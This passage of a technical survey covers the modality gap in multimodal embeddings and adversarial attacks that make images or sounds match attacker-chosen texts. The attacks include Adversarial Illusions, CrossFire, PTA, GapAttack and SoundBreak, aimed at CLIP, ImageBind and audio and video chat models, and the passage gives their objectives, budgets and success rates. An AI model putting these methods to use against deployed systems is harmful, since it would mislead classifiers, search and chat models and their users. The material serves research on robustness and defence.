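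Real models come close to this picture. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text embeddings. But individual embeddings vary along that direction, so the right angle is only approximate.

### A boundary between two captions

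If the gap is at right angles to the differences between texts, moving all the texts along it can't change which text is nearest to an image. The squared distance from image u to a text vⱼ shifted by αg is

|u − vⱼ|² − 2α g·u + 2α g·vⱼ + α²|g|²

Only the first and third terms involve the text, and g·vⱼ is the same for every text. All the distances therefore change by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. Chowers and colleagues prove this.

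Another of their theorems states that closing the gap makes an image's nearest text less likely to change under random noise. For example, suppose two captions lie on a plane, "dog" at (0.1, 0) and "frog" at (−0.1, 0). An image counts as a dog if it is to the right of the vertical line halfway between them. An image at (0.05, 0.8) is 0.05 to the right of this boundary, with a gap of 0.8 between it and the captions.

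If noise lowers "dog" by 0.01 and raises "frog" by 0.01, the boundary still passes through the midpoint but tilts to the right. At a height of 0.8 it moves 0.08 to the right, past the image, which now counts as a frog. At a height of 0.4 it moves only 0.04, so an image there would keep its label. The last column of the table gives the chance of a wrong label if the midpoint stays in place and each coordinate of each caption receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

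| Gap | Shift of the boundary in the example | Chance that random noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | almost none |

The general proof works the same way. If w is the difference between the two captions and u is the image's position relative to their midpoint, the image keeps its label as long as w·u plus a random term stays positive. The random term has variance 2σ²|u|², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Closing the gap shortens u without changing w·u, so the noise is less likely to change the label. The benefit is smaller in a real model than in this drawing, because an image also differs from the captions in many other directions, and noise in those directions also affects the label.

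### Correcting the gap by translation

Chowers and colleagues turn these theorems into a correction that needs no retraining. It takes the vector between the two averages, removes any part that lies along directions in which the texts vary, and shifts all the texts towards the images by what remains. The shifted texts no longer have length 1, so the system has to compare distances. If it ranked by dot products, the shift would add the same amount to every text's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

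Several pretrained models were tested on classification and on multiple-choice questions about pictures. When Gaussian noise was added to the text embeddings, the models' answers became more stable as the gap narrowed and less stable as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. The removal step sometimes leaves little of the gap. A looser version of this step, which ignores directions in which the texts vary only slightly, closed more of it. In one set of tests, the looser version lowered accuracy by less than 1% and made up to about 10% more answers stable.

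Quantisation is a more practical test, because systems often round stored embeddings to a few possible values to save space. This rounding acts like noise. Closing the gap before rounding greatly increased the share of nearest neighbours that stayed the same. Rounding errors don't always average to zero, so the best shift was the one that minimised the gap after rounding.

The theorem's assumptions fail for rephrasing, which moves many texts in a similar way and mostly in directions in which texts already vary. Changing "a photo of a dog" to "photograph of the dog" can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and Chowers and colleagues report that a new template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Closing the gap still raised accuracy under rephrasing on the picture questions, but that test changed more than the wording. It replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer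 and the wrong answers with random ones from other questions.

### Does closing the gap improve ordinary accuracy?

The correction leaves accuracy unchanged by design. Other ways of closing the gap have had mixed effects. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they got the best result by widening it, which raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%.

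Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better. Model size and other factors mattered more, and after controlling for them, the researchers found that smaller gaps went with better results. Simply shifting finished embeddings still didn't help. One reason is that images and texts are arranged differently within their own regions. When the researchers ranked each category's neighbours by image embeddings and again by text embeddings, on most datasets about half of all pairs of neighbours changed order, as they would by chance.

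Mager and colleagues instead closed the gap during training by fine-tuning CLIP on captioned photographs. Their own method swaps the image and the text in some pairs of each batch, so some of the wrong candidates come from the same modality. Moving the modalities apart then no longer lowers the loss as easily.

| Training method | Gap | Right caption first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
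| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| Extra terms that reward closeness and even spread | 0.12 | 76.3 | 43.6 |
| Swapping 1% of pairs | 0.12 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| Swapping 50% of pairs | 0.05 | 75.2 | 46.3 |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7 | 15.5 |

The size of the gap doesn't determine accuracy. Two methods that left the same gap of 0.12 differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, and the method with the smallest gap has the worst results.

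The method used to close the gap also affects accuracy. Sharma and Saxena shifted image embeddings by a fixed amount along the main gap direction, which changed 27% of the predicted categories and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. No prediction would have changed if the gap had been exactly at right angles to the differences between the category texts. Subtracting each modality's full average and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised accuracy by 2.5 points, whereas deleting the gap direction and then rescaling lowered it by 9.1 points.

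Closing the gap has a clearer benefit for tasks that depend on items' actual positions. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, found little or inconsistent change in search but better clustering, including in models that combine video, audio and text. Search depends only on how results are ranked, whereas a cluster of cat pictures and cat captions spreads out as the gap grows. However, an earlier analysis summarised in *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) found a particular benefit for image–text search.

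When images and texts share one search index, a text query tends to return other texts before the matching image. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, the score for finding the match in the other modality was 0.0002 out of 1. Subtracting each modality's average embedding raised it to 0.24.

Captioning models also depend on the position of embeddings. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy trained captioning models on ImageBind's text embeddings alone, then tested them on embeddings of images or sounds. Subtracting each modality's average embedding raised the score for word overlap with human captions from 33.5 to 53.8 out of 100 for images and from 21.8 to 26.7 for sounds. Also adding random noise during training raised the scores to 74.0 and 29.5.

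### Random noise is not an attack

The noise theorem concerns random changes to the text embeddings, so it doesn't show that closing the gap would stop an attacker. Someone attacking a photograph computes a change to its pixels that moves the image embedding in a chosen direction. In the two-caption example, the attacker pushes the image across the boundary rather than tilting the boundary as noise does. The image is 0.05 from the original boundary whether the gap is 0.8 or zero, so closing the gap doesn't increase the distance the attacker has to move it.

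The theorem on nearest neighbours holds for every image embedding, including one that an attacker has moved, so it implies that the correction can't undo a successful attack. If an altered photograph of a dog is nearest to "piano" before an exactly perpendicular shift of the text embeddings, it is still nearest to "piano" afterwards. Chowers and colleagues did not test inputs altered by optimised perturbations.

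Changing the representation itself may do more. In *Aligned, yet distinct*, Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks to separate what an image and its caption share from what is specific to each. Searches using the shared part returned deliberately misleading captions 2.5 to 3.4 times less often than searches using a comparable fine-tuned CLIP. This result doesn't cover altered images or recordings. An attacker may also exploit the gap by steering a perturbation along it or using it to build a hub, an item that lies close to many unrelated queries.

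## Changing one image or recording to match a chosen target

An attacker who has an encoder's weights can alter almost any photograph so that the encoder places it close to almost any chosen sentence, and few people would notice the changes. The same approach works on recordings, with some complications. Zhang and colleagues described the attack in 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. Earlier attacks on contrastive encoders mostly pushed an input away from its proper place without controlling where it ended up.

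Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a single input, such as a picture on a web page, and does not change the model or its training data. The attacker knows the encoder's weights but not which downstream system will use the embedding. The altered input should seem normal to people, but its embedding should match a target from another modality. Zhang and colleagues call such an input an adversarial illusion.

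### What the attack optimises

Let f be the encoder for the input x, and g the encoder for the target t. The attack searches for the change δ that minimises

L(δ) = 1 − cos(f(x + δ), g(t)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The target's embedding stays fixed, and PGD changes only the input, over 7,500 steps in these experiments.

Nothing in the formula refers to a classifier's categories, a search index or a captioning model. To see why the attacker can do without them, call the altered input's embedding u and the target's embedding v, both scaled to length 1. For any third embedding z of length 1,

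|u·z − v·z| ≤ |u − v| = √(2 − 2cos(u, v))

If u and v have a similarity of 0.96, the altered photograph's similarity to any category, caption or query differs from the target text's by at most 0.28, and usually by much less. A system that receives only the embedding will therefore tend to treat the photograph like the text. At a similarity of 0.57 the bound is 0.93, which guarantees almost nothing. The attack also works on captioners and image generators, though less reliably than on classifiers.

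The target can be a type of input that the application doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that describes photographs aloud for blind users. The program doesn't accept text, but an attacker can still choose a sentence, align a photograph with it and submit the photograph.

### Results on images

To test the attack, Zhang and colleagues took 100 random images from ImageNet and shuffled the labels, so that each image had a random target such as "A photo of a piano". An attack succeeded if the encoder ranked that text above the texts for the other categories. The first two rows of the table give the results for unaltered images, with their true labels and then with the random targets.

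| Largest change | ImageBind similarity | ImageBind success (%) | AudioCLIP similarity | AudioCLIP success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, true label | 0.29 | 67 | 0.14 | 27 |
| None, random target | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93 | 0.36 | 90 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100 | 0.65 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100 | 0.78 | 100 |
| 32/255 | 0.97 | 100 | 0.81 | 100 |

After a change of one step per colour value, ImageBind chose the attacker's label for 93% of the images. It had chosen the right label for only 67% of the unaltered images. With samples of only 100, a score of 100% is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

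These results are from 2023, but the attack still works on models of that generation. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, reran it in November 2026 on an OpenCLIP model with OpenAI's original CLIP weights. They used 550 images from three datasets and drew random targets from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With a budget of 32/255, an eighth of the full colour range, the model assigned all 550 images to their target categories. They ran the experiments on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The rerun doesn't show how well the attack works on newer embedders built from language models.

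An attack is easier when any wrong answer will do. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tested such attacks on ImageBind and two similar models, LanguageBind and UniBind. At a budget of 2/255, UniBind lost 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, 89% on the ESC-50 sounds and 78% on a set of thermal images.

### Why a false match can be closer than a true one

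In the table, true pairs of images and labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 on ImageBind, an angle of about 73 degrees. Altered images and their false labels averaged 0.96, or about 16 degrees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can create a closer match than any that occurs naturally.

The reported figures are averages, so the evidence for "any" is stronger at some perturbation budgets than at others. The similarities of true pairs had a standard deviation of 0.05. At 16/255, those of false pairs had a standard deviation of 0.02, so the two groups are very unlikely to overlap. At 1/255, the similarities of false pairs had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so some of these pairs may well have been no closer than a good true pair.

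The contrastive loss explains much of the difference, because its pull on a true pair fades once that pair ranks first. The attack's loss always gives the similarity a weight of 1, so PGD keeps moving the image closer to the target even after the target ranks first.

The attacker's problem is also much easier than training the model. Training has to find one set of weights that works for millions of pairs, and the text "A photo of a dog" has to match every photograph of a dog. The attacker only has to match one image to one target, and can adjust 150,528 colour values to do it.

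An image can be altered to match a chosen text despite the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. The gap limits how close ordinary images come to their texts, because their embeddings stay in the image region. An altered image's embedding can leave that region and move towards the texts, although a detector may then flag the image by its unusual position.

An attacker doesn't need such a close match to fool a classifier. When Sawai and Zhou attacked ImageBind, all their targeted classifications succeeded once the similarity reached 0.5. A closer match helps mainly when the attacker doesn't know the competing items, because a text with a similarity of 0.96 will outrank almost any of them.

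### Recordings and thermal images

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests on sound, each with 100 random pairs. In the classification test, an attack succeeded if the encoder assigned an AudioSet recording to the attacker's chosen category. In the retrieval test, it succeeded if the attacker's chosen caption ranked first for an AudioCaps recording. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Largest change | ImageBind, categories | ImageBind, captions | AudioCLIP, categories | AudioCLIP, captions |
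|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, true match | 23 | 13 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 13 | 1 | 93 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 48 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

On ImageBind, these attacks exploit emergent alignment. With a perturbation of 0.005, the false matches were no closer than the true ones. Average similarity for categories was 0.11 for both, while for captions it was 0.13 for false matches and 0.21 for true ones. With a perturbation of 0.05, the similarity of the false matches reached 0.78 for categories and 0.86 for captions.

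Against AudioCLIP, by contrast, the attack already had a 93% success rate for categories at the smallest budget, but the similarity to the target levelled off at about 0.41, even when the budget rose to 0.5. That was enough to rank the target first 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report the similarity of AudioCLIP's true pairs of sound and text, so their claim about unusually close matches rests on the images and on ImageBind's audio.

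The budgets for images and sounds look alike, since 1/255 is about 0.004, but they measure different things:

- For an image, 1/255 is one step in the brightness of one colour at one point.
- For AudioCLIP, the values describe the sound wave itself. If they run from −1 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.01 is 40 decibels below the loudest possible sound. Loud music could hide it, but a quiet room might not. A change of 0.5 is only 6 decibels below the maximum.
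- For ImageBind, the values belong to a mel spectrogram, a grid that records how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment. A change of 0.01 there alters a loudness level on the encoder's own scale.

The two models' results also can't be compared directly, because their units measure different kinds of change. AudioCLIP's 93% and ImageBind's 13% at 0.005 therefore don't show that AudioCLIP is easier to attack. Not every grid of values corresponds to a real recording, so an attacker who has altered a spectrogram still has to find a sound file that produces it.

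More recent work on audio changes the sound wave. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, compute one change against several CLAP models at once, using a loss that pulls the recording towards the target and pushes it away from its original meaning. They also try replacing the recording, for instance with a different gunshot, which is an option when the attacker doesn't need to keep a particular clip.

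Thermal images needed larger changes than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues cut pictures from street scenes, labelled them "Person" or "Street", and tried to make ImageBind choose the other label. ImageBind already chose the wrong label for 32% of the unaltered pictures. This rose to 39% with changes of 1/255, 87% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. With only two labels to choose from, a similarity of 0.28 was enough for complete success. The similarities may have been lower than for ordinary images because a thermal image has one channel instead of three, so the attacker has a third as many values to change.

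### Matching any text to any image

Most of the targets in those image tests were the names of ordinary objects. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, tried to match images with arbitrary texts, and chose toxic comments to make the point. Their attack minimises half the squared distance between the two embeddings:

½ |f(x + δ) − g(t)|²

This matches the length of the target's embedding as well as its direction. The attack has no fixed budget and takes small steps until the embeddings match. That took 8,000 to 40,000 steps, depending on the step size. The researchers measured the damage to the image afterwards.

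The tests used 68 comments of one token (a word or part of a word), 332 of two tokens and 592 of three, and ImageBind matched the altered image to the intended comment every time. In one test, a single ImageNet photograph was altered to match each of the 68 one-token comments in turn. Salman and colleagues also altered five different pictures, showing a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel, until ImageBind classified them all as "speed limit 70".

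A success rate of 100% means less when the size of the change isn't limited, because the attack can keep going until it succeeds. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.09 for the one-token comments, or about 23 steps out of 255, which is more than Zhang and colleagues allowed in most of their tests. For the three-token comments it averaged 0.03, or about 8 steps. Most values changed far less. Salman and colleagues report an image quality of 43 to 47 decibels on a standard scale, which corresponds to a typical change of one or two steps. Their tests show that a small change can make a given image match almost any short text, but not how the success rate depends on the size of the change.

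### CrossFire: converting the target first

The attacks described so far pull an image towards a text, across the modality gap. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggest avoiding the gap. Their attack, CrossFire, first turns the target text into an image with Stable Diffusion or into a sound with Stable Audio. It then alters the attacker's image or recording to match the generated one.

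CrossFire minimises the squared distance between two embeddings scaled to length 1, which is exactly twice the loss that Zhang and colleagues use, so the two methods differ mainly in their choice of target.

Dou and colleagues use one example to argue that a generated picture is a better target than a text. On ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to a generated picture of a tiger, but only 0.29 to the text "A huge tiger". But two images normally have a higher similarity than an image and a text, whatever they show. Before any attack, the images in their ImageNet test had an average similarity of 0.42 to the generated tiger, compared with 0.03 to the text. Sawai and Zhou point out that CrossFire's similarities are on a different scale from those of attacks that aim at a text.

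CrossFire's own tests measured the output of systems that use ImageBind's embeddings. When changes to ImageNet images were limited to 8/255, 93% of the pictures generated from them counted as tigers, compared with 49% for the earlier attack. For AudioCaps recordings with changes limited to 0.01, the figures were 87% and 19%. All the main image tests used the same target, "A huge tiger", and the classifier judging the results could choose from only ten animals. A generated picture could therefore count as a tiger if it looked more like one than like any of the other nine.

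The attack did worse with a two-part target, "A dog is playing ball". At 16/255, 56% of the generated pictures and 14% of the generated texts contained both the dog and the ball, compared with 26% and 4% for the earlier attack.

Targeting an image has a drawback that these tests didn't reveal. An altered photograph that closely copies the embedding of a generated tiger will be about as similar to the word "tiger" as the generated picture is. The attacker loses the unusually close match that targeting the text directly would give, so the photograph has little advantage over real pictures of tigers.

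### PTA: aiming at many wordings

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on the exact text it targeted, but an attacker often won't know what text people will use. A dishonest seller may expect customers to search for handbags, but can't tell whether they will type "red leather handbag" or "lightweight canvas tote". A different group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* that wording mattered a great deal. An image aimed at "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that query but fell sharply for "A walking elephant".

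Their answer, Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA), uses a set of example texts t₁ to t_N that stand in for the unknown one. It also uses M ordinary images x₁ to x_M that show the target concept. The loss is

1 − (1/N) Σⱼ cos(f(x + δ), g(tⱼ)) + α (1/M) Σᵢ |f(x + δ) − f(xᵢ)|

The first part pulls the altered image towards the average of the example texts. The last term keeps it near real images, and α sets the weight of this term.

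Matching the average of many caption embeddings brings an image closer to the captions overall than matching a single caption does. Suppose that captions about elephants have an average similarity of 0.64 to one another. An image that matches one of them perfectly then has an average similarity of 0.64 to the rest. The average of all the caption embeddings has length √0.64 = 0.8, and an image whose embedding points in the same direction has an average similarity of 0.80 to the captions. Averaging just ten random captions would give about 0.78, which is most of the benefit.

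Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks at 8/255 on three models: ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, which handles images, text and audio. They tested each attack on texts it had not used. In the search test, the altered image had to come first for a text query. The results are averages over the three models and two datasets:

| Attack | What the image moves towards | Classification (%) | Search (%) |
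|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Illusions | one text | 93 | 46 |
| CrossFire | an image generated from the text | 35 | 0 |
| PTA | the average of many texts | 98 | 78 |

CrossFire's failure in search fits the drawback described above, since the altered image had to outrank every real picture in the collection. The original attack did well in classification because category texts are similar, so a match with one is nearly a match with the others. Captions vary more, so PTA's advantage is larger there. On captioned photographs from MSCOCO, PTA raised the success rate from 20% to 71% for ImageBind, but only from 10% to 31% for One-PEACE, whose embeddings are more spread out.

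In a smaller test on MSCOCO, choosing a better single caption raised the original attack's success rate only from 14% with a random caption to 18% with the most central of 5,000, while PTA reached 49%. PTA also lost a smaller share of its success when the example captions came from a different dataset, falling from 56% to 44%, while the original attack fell from 14% to 4%.

PTA has terms for both modalities, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues turned off the image term for the results in the table by setting α to zero. The image term makes the altered image harder to detect but weakens its match with the target. If the altered embedding has to stay within a distance r of the average image embedding, it can't come closer to the average text embedding than the gap between the two averages minus r. With a gap of 0.82 and an r of 0.5, it stays at least 0.32 away. With the image term switched on,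 84% of PTA's classification attacks both passed a filter for unusual embeddings and succeeded, compared with 20% for the original attack.

The results for sound depended heavily on the test. At a budget of 0.01, both attacks had a 100% success rate in classification on XmediaNet recordings. On AudioSet with ImageBind, the original attack reached 9% and PTA 10%, far below the original attack's 67% in 2023. The earlier test used the exact target text, which may account for part of the difference. Averaging helped more clearly in retrieval. On AudioCaps with ImageBind, the original attack never matched a recording to an unseen caption, while PTA did so for 66% of them.

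Altering a text to match an image succeeds much less often than altering an image. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of a text's tokens, PTA succeeded in 37% of classification tests and 24% of searches, compared with 26% and 11% for the original attack.

They also tested whether an altered image can mislead a system in a modality the attacker never used, by aiming an image at a concept through texts and other images and checking whether it matched sounds of that concept. The attack mostly failed on ImageBind, where PTA succeeded in 11% of classification tests and 9% of searches. ImageBind learned its sounds from video frames, so a real photograph of a dog has a direct link to a bark, while an altered image that imitates the word "dog" has only a weaker, emergent link to it. On LanguageBind, which ties every modality to text, the attack succeeded in 40% of searches but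 only 17% of classification tests.

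## What classifiers, captioners and generators do with a realigned embedding

An altered photograph that a classifier labels "piano" won't necessarily make an image generator draw a piano. Classifiers and search engines compare an embedding with a list of candidates and pick the closest. Captioners and image generators instead pass the embedding to a decoder, a network that turns it into words or pixels. Training prepares a decoder only for embeddings like those in its training data.

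### Why a ranking is easier to change

To rank first, the target only has to score higher than the other candidates, and moving the image's embedding at right angles to the differences between the candidates' embeddings doesn't change their order. But a decoder uses every component of the embedding. ClipCap, a simple captioner, uses a small network to convert a CLIP image embedding into ten vectors, and the language model GPT-2 continues from these as if they were the start of a sentence. ClipCap was trained on embeddings of ordinary images, so its training doesn't determine what it will write for an embedding unlike those.

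Attacks that only match an input's embedding to a text's often produce unusual embeddings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran four anomaly detectors on altered inputs for LanguageBind, and each detector ranked these inputs, on average, among roughly the most unusual 1%.

Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind without using its weights and found that classifiers and generators responded differently. They first stopped altering each image once the classifier chose the target, which happened for 98% of the images. The average similarity to the target was then 0.26, slightly below the 0.29 of true pairs. When they generated pictures from these embeddings, a separate classifier never ranked the target first and ranked it in the top five for only 3%. Continuing the attack raised the average similarity to 0.37. Classification success stayed at 98%, but the separate classifier now ranked the target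 first for 38% of the generated pictures and in the top five for 58%.

### Pictures and texts generated from altered images

With access to ImageBind's weights and a budget of 16/255, the attack reached a similarity of 0.96 and worked much better on generators. Zhang and colleagues generated the pictures with BindDiffusion, a diffusion model that accepts ImageBind embeddings, and labelled everything with a separate image classifier. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each label ranked first, with the top-five percentage in brackets.

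| Picture | Original label | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85 (99) | 0 (0) |
| Altered photographs | 77 (95) | 0 (0) |
| Generated from the originals | 42 (64) | 0 (2) |
| Generated from the altered photographs | 0 (1) | 64 (92) |

The separate classifier still labelled most altered photographs correctly, so the perturbation had not drawn the target into the picture. Yet the generator produced the attacker's object more reliably than it reproduced the object in an unaltered photograph. One likely reason is that a photograph also contains a background and other objects, whereas the altered embedding closely matches a short text naming one thing. The paper also says that the test included only photographs for which generation had worked, which is hard to reconcile with the 42% success rate on unaltered photographs.

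To test text generation, Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images to match "A criminal with a gun" and had PandaGPT describe them. GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, then judged whether each description mentioned anything unsafe. It flagged none of the descriptions of unaltered images. For altered images, the paper reports 68% in its table but 64% in its prose. Either figure is weak evidence of precise control, because the test used only one target text and any mention of danger counted as a success. PandaGPT handled thermal embeddings so poorly that the researchers used ImageBind's encoder for ordinary images instead.

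Both generators were weak even without an attack. BindDiffusion produced poor pictures from many unaltered inputs, and PandaGPT, which had been fine-tuned only on image-text pairs, sometimes described a sound as if it were a picture. Zhang and colleagues expected better generators to make the attack more effective. That is plausible, but a better decoder could also work well on a narrower range of embeddings.

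### GapAttack: choosing where the embedding lands

An attack's success against a decoder depends on more than similarity to the target. Sawai and Zhou saved each altered image when its similarity to the target text first reached 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and gave the saved versions to two ClipCap captioners. The success rate often peaked at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, although the attack could reach higher similarities.

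They suspected that the position of the embedding relative to the image and text regions also mattered. To measure it, they defined a modality axis, the direction from the average image embedding ū to the average text embedding v̄:

a = (v̄ − ū) / |v̄ − ū|

Ordinary images occupy a narrow band along this axis. For OpenCLIP, the standard deviation of their positions was 5.3% of the distance between the two averages. An attack that only raises an image's similarity to a text moves its embedding out of that band and towards the texts.

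Their attack, GapAttack, adds a placement term to the usual objective. With u for the altered image's embedding and v for the target text's, both of length 1, it maximises

u · v + λ (v − u) · a

The second term rewards an embedding for staying on the image side of the target, and λ sets how much this counts. Rearranging the formula gives

u · (v − λa) + λ v · a

The last part is constant for a given target, so GapAttack is equivalent to an ordinary similarity attack aimed at v − λa, the target text's embedding shifted towards the images. CrossFire, which also aims at the image side, did well on image generation but failed in search.

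Sawai and Zhou set λ by attacking the images with different values and comparing the results at a similarity of 0.5. They chose the value at which the altered images had the same average position along the axis as the unaltered ones. This gave a λ of 0.5 for OpenCLIP and 0.4 for ImageBind. The calibration uses only the encoder, so an attacker doesn't need to know which captioner or generator will receive the embedding.

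### What the placement term changes

On OpenCLIP, the placement term raised the attack's success rate on captioning. It made no difference on classification, where the attack already succeeded every time without it. The table gives success rates in per cent for 350 images.

| Attack | Classification | Captioner trained on MSCOCO images | Captioner trained on web images | Captioner trained on texts |
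|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 100.0 | 44.0 | 55.7 | – |
| Placement along a random direction | 99.7 | 37.1 | 48.6 | – |
| Placement on the image side (GapAttack) | 100.0 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 72.0 |
| Placement on the text side | – | 36.0 | 38.6 | 57.4 |

A random direction did worse than no placement term, so the gain comes from this particular axis and not from having an extra term. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the peak, which suggests that an embedding can move too far towards the image side.

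The last column fits poorly with the idea that a decoder works best in the region it was trained on. The captioner in that column was trained on text embeddings, yet it produced the target more often when the altered image's embedding stayed among the image embeddings.

A different explanation, which Sawai and Zhou didn't test, is that similarity to a text has two parts. One comes from what all texts share, which says nothing about the target, and the other from what is specific to that text. Suppose the target has a component of 0.5 along the modality axis, and let s be the direction of everything else in it. Then

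u · v = 0.5 (u · a) + 0.87 (u · s)

An altered image with a similarity of 0.5 to the target and a position of 0.3 along the axis has a specific match, u · s, of 0.40. At −0.3, where ordinary images might lie, the same similarity requires a specific match of 0.75. Keeping the image on its own side of the axis therefore forces the attack to copy more of what distinguishes "piano" from other texts, which would help any captioner, whatever it was trained on. This requirement would also explain why a random direction doesn't help.

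Sawai and Zhou repeated the comparison on ImageBind with 100 images, using BindDiffusion and a captioner they trained themselves. In the search test, the altered image had to retrieve the one real picture of the target category from a collection of 1,000. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first for similarity alone and then for GapAttack.

| Similarity to target | Captioning | Image generation | Search |
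|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 / 24 | 24 / 30 | 14 / 17 |
| 0.4 | 38 / 47 | 57 / 60 | 43 / 31 |
| 0.5 | 44 / 49 | 69 / 82 | 44 / 45 |
| 0.6 | 48 / 51 | 80 / 84 | 50 / 51 |
| 0.7 | 45 / 56 | 81 / 90 | 62 / 53 |

GapAttack did better at captioning and image generation in every row. Success at image generation rose with similarity under both attacks, so it was mainly captioning that did not improve steadily.

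The search results are mixed. Across the nine levels tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, GapAttack did better than similarity alone at three, equally well at one and worse at five. At 0.9 it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 57% for similarity alone. Part of the reason is that the two terms in GapAttack's objective conflict. With λ at 0.4, the embedding that maximises the objective can have a similarity to the target text as low as √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, so even a slightly imperfect attack may never reach 0.9. This conflict doesn't explain the 12-point loss at 0.4, which is also evidence against the explanation based on specific content.

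Several choices make these results look stronger than they are:

- A caption or generated picture counted as a success if the target was among the ten closest of 1,000 categories. For unaltered images, about 2% of captions passed this test.
- On OpenCLIP, the text encoder that judged the captions belonged to the model under attack.
- The OpenCLIP table reports each attack at whichever similarity level turned out best for it, which raises every figure.
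- The ImageBind samples are small. The lead of 13 points in image generation at a similarity of 0.5 amounts to 13 pictures.
- All the attacks used a budget of 32/255, twice that of the generation tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the advantage may differ for fainter changes.

The captioning gain on OpenCLIP is the firmest result, since it comes from the largest sample and has two controls.

### Disrupting models that take sound, video and text

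In chat models that accept sound, video and text, encoders pass a sequence of vectors to a language model, which acts as the decoder. These models don't rank items in a shared space. An attack can disrupt such a model, so that it gives any wrong answer, or control it, so that it gives the answer the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that attacks on models for sound or video are less common in the literature than attacks on models for images and text.

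In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a model's weights to compute a ten-second sound meant to disrupt it. They added the sound to every clip's audio track, repeating it where necessary, and left the video and the question unchanged. Of the six objectives they tried, one pushed the audio encoder's output away from its original position, another lowered the probability of the right answer, and the others interfered with the language model's attention or internal states.

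The table shows some of the results for VideoLLaMA2, an open model, on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. The last column compares the energy of the original recording with that of the added noise. At 0 decibels they are equal, and below that the noise is stronger.

| Objective | Right answers that became wrong (%) | Recording relative to noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the encoder's output | 89.1 | −1.8 |
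| Draw more attention to the sound | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| Lower the probability of the right answer | 10.3 | −11.5 |
| All six combined | 96.0 | −6.2 |

The combined attack cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. Random guessing would score higher on multiple-choice questions, so the added sound steered the model towards wrong answers rather than just masking useful information. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so low confidence would be a poor warning sign.

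Hussain and colleagues used large noise budgets, from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is the full amplitude of the recording. In the 96% attack, the noise had about four times the energy of the recording. The paper describes effective attacks as having low perceptual distortion, based partly on a measure that compares spectrograms as images. Among attacks with noise no stronger than the recording, the best changed 56% of the correct answers.

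The disruption was also specific to the dataset and the model. The combined attack, computed on AVQA, changed only 13.8% of correct answers on Music-AVQA, which asks about musical performances. When Hussain and colleagues computed the encoder attack on Music-AVQA instead, it changed 89.1% of correct answers on Music-AVQA but 2.3% on AVQA.

Attacks optimized to lower the probability of the right answer succeeded only 5.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.4% on Qwen3-Omni, even with access to the weights. The Qwen models still may not be robust, because the success rate of the same objective on VideoLLaMA2 rose from 10.3% to 93.2% in a longer run with more clips. The encoder attack did have less effect on the newest model, Qwen3-Omni, where it lowered the similarity between the original and altered encoder outputs only to 0.93, compared with 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2.

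### Making a model give a chosen answer

Much smaller changes can let an attacker control a model that takes only sound and text. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio using only its audio encoder's weights. They recorded a target phrase with a synthetic voice and computed one perturbation that moved the encoder's output for any recording towards its output for that phrase. The objective averages the cosine similarity between the two outputs over every moment of the recording, so the altered sound has to match the whole sequence.

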